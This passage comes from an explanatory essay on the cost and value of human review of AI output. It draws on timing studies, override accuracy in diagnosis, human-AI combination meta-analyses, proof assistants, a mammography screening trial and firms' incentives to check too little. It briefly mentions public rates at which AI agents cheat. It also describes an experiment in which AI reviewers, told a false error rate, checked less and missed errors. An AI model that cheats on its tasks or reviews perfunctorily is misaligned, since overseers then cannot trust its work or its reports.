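Review limits how much time even a perfect model can save. Lijo points out that if every GPT-5 result were acceptable but an expert still spent 109 minutes on each, the process could be at most 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. At the energy supplier, prompting and review take eight minutes, so each letter takes at least 40% of the original 20 minutes, even if every draft is faultless.

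The same effect appears on a smaller scale in shorter writing tasks. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports a timed experiment in which people who wrote a short essay without AI took an average of 269 seconds. Two groups who received AI suggestions as they wrote took 250 and 248 seconds, a saving of 7% to 8%, and had suggestions on their screens for 109 to 112 of those seconds. The suggestions appeared only when people stopped typing, so much of the time that AI saved on writing apparently went into reading and considering its ideas, though some people may have been thinking about their own next sentence.

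Review can take much less time. An editor at Bergens Tidende estimates that reporters check AI summaries in a couple of minutes at most. A newsroom could measure the time saved by timing reviews on the approval screen for a month, then timing reporters as they write a random selection of the summaries without AI.

### Errors that a timed study leaves out

A faster process can leave more errors for somebody else to fix. Lijo's break-even defect cost is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of tasks with an error. If an error takes longer than this to fix later, the faster process loses more time than it saves.

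Lijo applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, which works out to about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer. The AI therefore saved time overall only if a consultant could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, and a client may already have acted on the answer by then.

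The energy supplier can apply the same idea to money. Its extra errors cost $50 each, and it would break even if they cost $227 each. An error that leads the supplier to cut off a family's heating would cost far more, so the average cost per error could rise above $227 even if most errors were trivial.

Sometimes AI makes work slower but better. Lijo cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using AI took about two minutes longer per case and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. Measuring only time would miss that improvement. A hospital would have to decide whether the better reasoning was worth the extra time, but the published score doesn't measure how many wrong diagnoses that reasoning would prevent.

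Lijo also ran an experiment in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs written by another, looking up figures in company filings. About 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told some reviewers that the rate was only 3%. They made about seven fewer lookups per brief than reviewers given the correct rate, and they let errors through in 22.5% of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewers let none through. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours of later work. By that count, the misinformed reviewers saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work, so a manager who looked only at review times would have preferred the wrong group. The reviewers were AI models, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

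### What official estimates include

Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission commissioned a study of its likely costs. In an impact assessment that drew on the study, the Commission forecast that organisations using a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight.

At €40 an hour, that would pay for 125 to 200 hours a year. The energy supplier's reviewers spend 1,000 hours a month reading drafts, so they would use up the annual amount in about three or four working days. The forecast may be reasonable for a system that makes a few dozen important recommendations a month, but it is far too low for one that produces thousands of texts, each of which somebody has to read. The Commission also made the forecast before generative AI became common in offices. Because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the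 earliest, nobody can yet compare it with what organisations spend to comply.

The draft assessment that the UK regulator, the ICO, published in March 2026 for its guidance on automated decisions is even narrower. It priced the time to read the guidance at £111 per organisation. This assumed that one manager, at £35 an hour, would read about 14,000 words at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes. The ICO calls this a lower bound, since several teams in a large organisation may need to read the guidance. It estimates that about 44,000 UK businesses use automated decision-making, so one reading at each would cost about £4.9 million in total.

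The ICO lists other costs without pricing them, including changing internal processes and contracts, checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering people's requests. It also doesn't price the time of the reviewers who would provide meaningful human involvement. This is because the assessment covers only the effect of the guidance, and most of these duties come from the legislation. An organisation therefore can't use the £111 figure to work out what a meaningful check would cost.

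The assessment's main saving, £4.7 million a year from a reduced need for legal advice, has a similar problem. A table lists it as a benefit of the guidance, but a footnote elsewhere says it comes from the legislation, not the guidance. If the ICO leaves out the legislation's costs, it should leave out this saving too.

In the energy supplier's office, three hours and ten minutes is enough to review about 32 letters. An organisation could start its own estimate by timing its reviews.

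## When a human check is worth its price

Human review takes time and can also make the output worse. As Axios noted, people don't always make better decisions than AI, though keeping a human in the loop assumes they do. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When overrides add errors

In October 2026, Microsoft published a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to imitate a panel of physicians. The company presented it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical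 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These cases were simulations. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the physician or AI system starts with a short summary and must request any other finding, such as a test result, from a separate AI model. The study therefore can't show whether patients would do better, but Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. The physicians also worked alone, whereas a hospital could ask a team of specialists about a case this hard. The gap was smaller in a study of emergency diagnosis described in Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), where an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

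Suppose a hospital uses a system that is 83% accurate on 1,000 hard cases, and a physician reviews every diagnosis. The physician overrides 100 of them, including 60 of the 170 that are wrong. This is far better than choosing 100 at random, which would include about 17 wrong diagnoses. But if the physician's own answer is right in just 36% of those 60 cases, the overrides correct about 22 errors and replace 40 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 83% to about 81%.

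Overrides improve accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the AI in the cases they override. The physician in this example is good at finding the AI's mistakes but bad at fixing them, so the hospital would do better if the physician ordered another test or consulted a specialist instead of substituting their own diagnosis.

This argument, like Green's critique of oversight mandates, is weaker for text that people can check against a source. When a claims handler rejects a correct letter, someone rereads the policy and writes another, so the false alarm wastes time but rarely adds an error.

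### How people and AI do together

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which would put the average combined result at roughly the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

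That analysis is now mostly of historical interest, but its main finding has held up for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Without eight outliers the shortfall shrinks to 0.20, so its direction is more certain than its size.

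The comparison is somewhat biased against human-AI combinations. Researchers identify the better performer only after the experiment, and the result depends partly on luck. An organisation has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly. The experiments also cover many kinds of joint work, such as writing and brainstorming, and the review of finished outputs. On the other hand, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many probably tested models weaker than today's. A stronger model would make it harder for a person to improve the result.

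People and AI did better together when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. If it holds, employers should ask reviewers to contribute what the AI lacks rather than repeat its work.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the newer analysis, so it is an example of the problem it studies. The agents screened 15,495 records. A person spending a minute on each would need about 258 hours, and more as the analysis updates itself with new papers. The researchers instead checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer checked another 30 and found no wrong numbers in the data the agents had extracted. By the rule of three, up to 10% of the papers could still contain a wrong number, even if the checking model never misses an error. That error rate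 is probably acceptable for an average over 420 papers, but it wouldn't be for patients' prescriptions.

### What accuracy scores leave out

People provide accountability, local knowledge, a right of appeal and a chance of noticing unusual failures, which is the usual reply to the accuracy argument. Few of these benefits require a person to read every output.

Accountability requires a person or organisation that will answer for the result. An executive who chose the system, saw its test results and accepted its error rate can answer for 10,000 letters without reading any of them. Adding a junior employee's signature to each letter may only give the company somebody to blame. A person still needs to review the individual output when the law or a profession's rules require personal judgement, as when a lawyer signs a court filing, or when a UK organisation wants to say that a significant decision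 had meaningful human involvement.

Local knowledge matters when relevant facts never reach the system. In Microsoft's simulations, anyone could get an answer from the gatekeeper by asking the right question. A doctor in a clinic may notice that a patient winces when sitting down, or that a daughter answers every question for her mother. Someone has to be present to notice such things, but doesn't necessarily have to review the AI's output. The doctor could instead enter the observations before the system suggests a diagnosis.

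With a right of appeal, a person checks an output only when somebody objects to it. If 2% of the insurer's 10,000 customers appeal each month and each appeal takes half an hour, handlers spend 100 hours a month on appeals. Checking every letter for four minutes would take about 670 hours. Appeals can replace routine review if customers can recognise a fault and the company can undo the harm. A patient who isn't told about a tumour on their scan wouldn't know to appeal.

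The best reason to have a person check every output is to catch unusual failures. Suppose a laboratory's software files one patient's blood results under another patient's name. The AI may reason perfectly from those results and still recommend the wrong treatment, and a test that always supplies the right file would never reveal the problem. If this happens once in 5,000 cases, a random sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including it, whereas a nurse who knows the patient might spot it immediately.

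A check is worth the nurse's time if a single failure could do severe, irreversible harm and the nurse would probably recognise it. The check can be short, because the nurse only needs to confirm that the results and the treatment make sense for this patient. But people are bad at finding errors they almost never see, so the hospital should also have software compare the names and dates of birth.

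### Outputs that software can verify

For some outputs, software can do the whole check. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. A mathematician or an AI system writes the statement and the proof in a formal language the program can read. A small core of the program, called the kernel, does the final check, so people have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. The program rejects wrong proofs without using any reviewer's time, even if an AI system submits a thousand of them.

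A proof also covers more than a test does. Programmers can test a sorting program on a few hundred lists, but a proof can establish that it works on every possible list. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this "easy verification", where checking an answer costs much less than fully understanding how the AI reached it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work.)

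People still have to decide whether the statement proved is the one they meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its payment program never lets a customer withdraw more than the account holds. A programmer states this as "the balance never falls below zero" and stores balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Some proof assistants define subtraction on these numbers so that 30 − 50 equals 0. The statement is then true of any program, so the proof assistant accepts it even if the program lets a customer with £30 withdraw £50.

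Finding this mistake takes someone who understands both banking and the formal language. But they only have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may run to 20 lines when the proof runs to 20,000, so the check takes about the same amount of work however long the proof is. A proof also can't show that its assumptions hold outside the computer, for example that the bank entered the customer's opening balance correctly.

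Most office work can't be formally proved correct, because nobody can write down in logic what makes a refusal letter considerate or a summary well balanced. But software can check parts of it, such as whether a letter's deadline matches the policy, a column of figures adds up, or a cited court case exists. A reader must still judge whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, and can now spend all the available time on that.

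### Fewer readings, more cancers found

An organisation can also keep human judgement but use less of it. In breast screening, two radiologists commonly read each mammogram separately. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this standard with AI-supported screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support.

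*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that at an interim stage, with about 80,000 women, the trial had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI support in the interim results, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

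*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results, which cover about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though this difference could be due to chance.

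The workload figure works out to about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. A radiologist still looked at every examination, and the reduction came from skipping second readings that were unlikely to find anything. The same kind of software can also add work without replacing any readings. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, it served as a third reader after two radiologists and could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it, which may catch more cancers.

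The AI in MASAI was an image classifier that gives each examination a risk score, not a generative model. An insurer can copy the design, with one reader for most letters and two for risky ones, but it can't assume the same results. It would need a score that separates risky letters from safe ones as well as the mammography software separates scans, and a way to find the faults it missed, as the Swedish researchers did by counting the cancers that appeared between screenings.

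### The case that firms will check too little

A human check can be worth its price to society but not to the company that pays for it. Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory around this problem. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce, while checking it still takes human time and experience, so verification becomes the scarce input that limits how much value anyone gets from AI.

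In their model, a company can safely automate a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage and verification costs less than the most the company is willing to spend on it. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Is automation cheaper than a worker? | Is checking affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A proof that a proof assistant can check |
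| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year business strategy |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a burst pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Settling a family feud |

Checking is expensive when it takes a long time to find out whether the output was right. An expert can read a business strategy in an afternoon, but nobody will know for years whether it was right. The company pays the expert more for taking responsibility for the outcome than for the reading. Catalini and colleagues fear that companies will automate tasks in the runaway risk zone anyway, because they save money immediately while the harm comes later, often to someone else.

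Their formal argument is short. Each company increases its checking effort, v, until a little more would cost as much as the company itself would gain from it:

κ′(v) = ϑH

Here κ′(v) is the cost of a little more checking, H is the harm this extra checking would prevent across the economy, and ϑ is the share of that harm the company would otherwise bear. Society bears all of the harm, so the best level of checking for society is the one where ϑ = 1. Each additional bit of checking costs more than the last, so a company with a smaller ϑ stops checking sooner.

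For the energy supplier with 10,000 letters a month, a six-minute review costs $4 per letter, and fixing the faults it finds adds an average of $0.96. Reviewers catch faults in 12% of letters, and each fault would do $50 of harm, so the review prevents $6 of harm per letter, $1.04 more than the review and fixes cost. But if customers bear $40 of each $50, the review saves the supplier only $1.20 per letter, and the supplier loses $3.76 on every letter it checks. The review saves the supplier money only if the supplier bears more than about $41 of the harm from each fault.

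Checking can also benefit other companies. An insurer that discovers a popular AI model misreads wear-and-tear clauses has little reason to tell its competitors, who would benefit without paying for the check. Training reviewers can benefit competitors too. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If those workers never learn the job, there will be fewer experienced reviewers later. Scarcity should raise reviewers' pay and encourage training, but a company that trains a beginner for five years may lose that person to a rival that paid nothing for the training.

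The claim about scarcity is convincing for some kinds of work, such as reporting software flaws, where Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can go. The claim is less convincing as a general law, because proof assistants and the Swedish trial both show that better methods can reduce the human time a check takes. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools help, but warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both systems make the same mistakes.

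### Forces that could correct the incentive

Liability can make the supplier pay for harm to its customers, but only if they claim. If a quarter of the harmed customers recovered their $40, each error would cost the supplier an average of $20, which is still too little to justify the review. About 78% would have to recover it before the review was worth paying for. Few people will pursue a company over an hour lost to a wrong bill, so liability works best for large harms that a victim can trace. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect companies to keep paying for expert checks in fields such as health care and finance.

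A regulator could make up for missing claims with larger penalties. If it discovered one error in 100, a fine of about $3,100 for each discovered error would give the supplier enough reason to review its letters. The rule would have to penalise the error itself, because a supplier liable only for carelessness may find a quick approval by an employee cheaper than a real check and nearly as useful in court.

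Liability insurance can weaken or strengthen a company's incentive to check AI outputs. A company that pays a flat premium bears even less of the cost of its mistakes, so it has less reason to check. An insurer could restore the incentive by testing its clients' reviewers with planted errors and charging more when the reviewers miss them. To set those prices, the insurer needs data on how often AI systems fail and what the failures cost. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit. They also concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, which could affect the whole economy at once.

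Reputation gives firms a reason to check AI outputs when customers can see quality. A law firm that cites invented cases may be named in a published ruling that future clients can read. Energy customers can easily compare prices but not the accuracy of letters, so a supplier that checks carefully has higher costs and little commercial benefit. Catalini and colleagues describe this as a "lemons market", in which buyers can't tell good work from bad, and cheap, unchecked work displaces the rest. They expect work with labels such as "human-approved" to sell for more because the labels are costly to fake. But a token approval costs almost nothing, so the label would mean little without evidence such as a measured catch rate.

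Competition rewards whatever buyers can compare, such as price. A rival that skips the review saves almost $5 per letter and can charge less. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports the researchers' concern that such pressure leads companies to use AI systems before people have fully checked them. But competition can also favour careful developers. For example, developers whose agents rarely cheat can advertise their results in Gray Swan's public cheating rates. Catalini predicts a shift to "liability as a service", in which software companies compete by promising to pay when their AI fails.

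That prediction may be right, but the theory doesn't establish how much checking companies neglect. Surveys such as Glean's find plenty of unchecked work, but some of it may be too trivial to be worth checking. A regulator could pay experts to review a random sample of letters that companies had sent unread, then compare the cost of that review with the losses the faults had caused everyone, including the customers.
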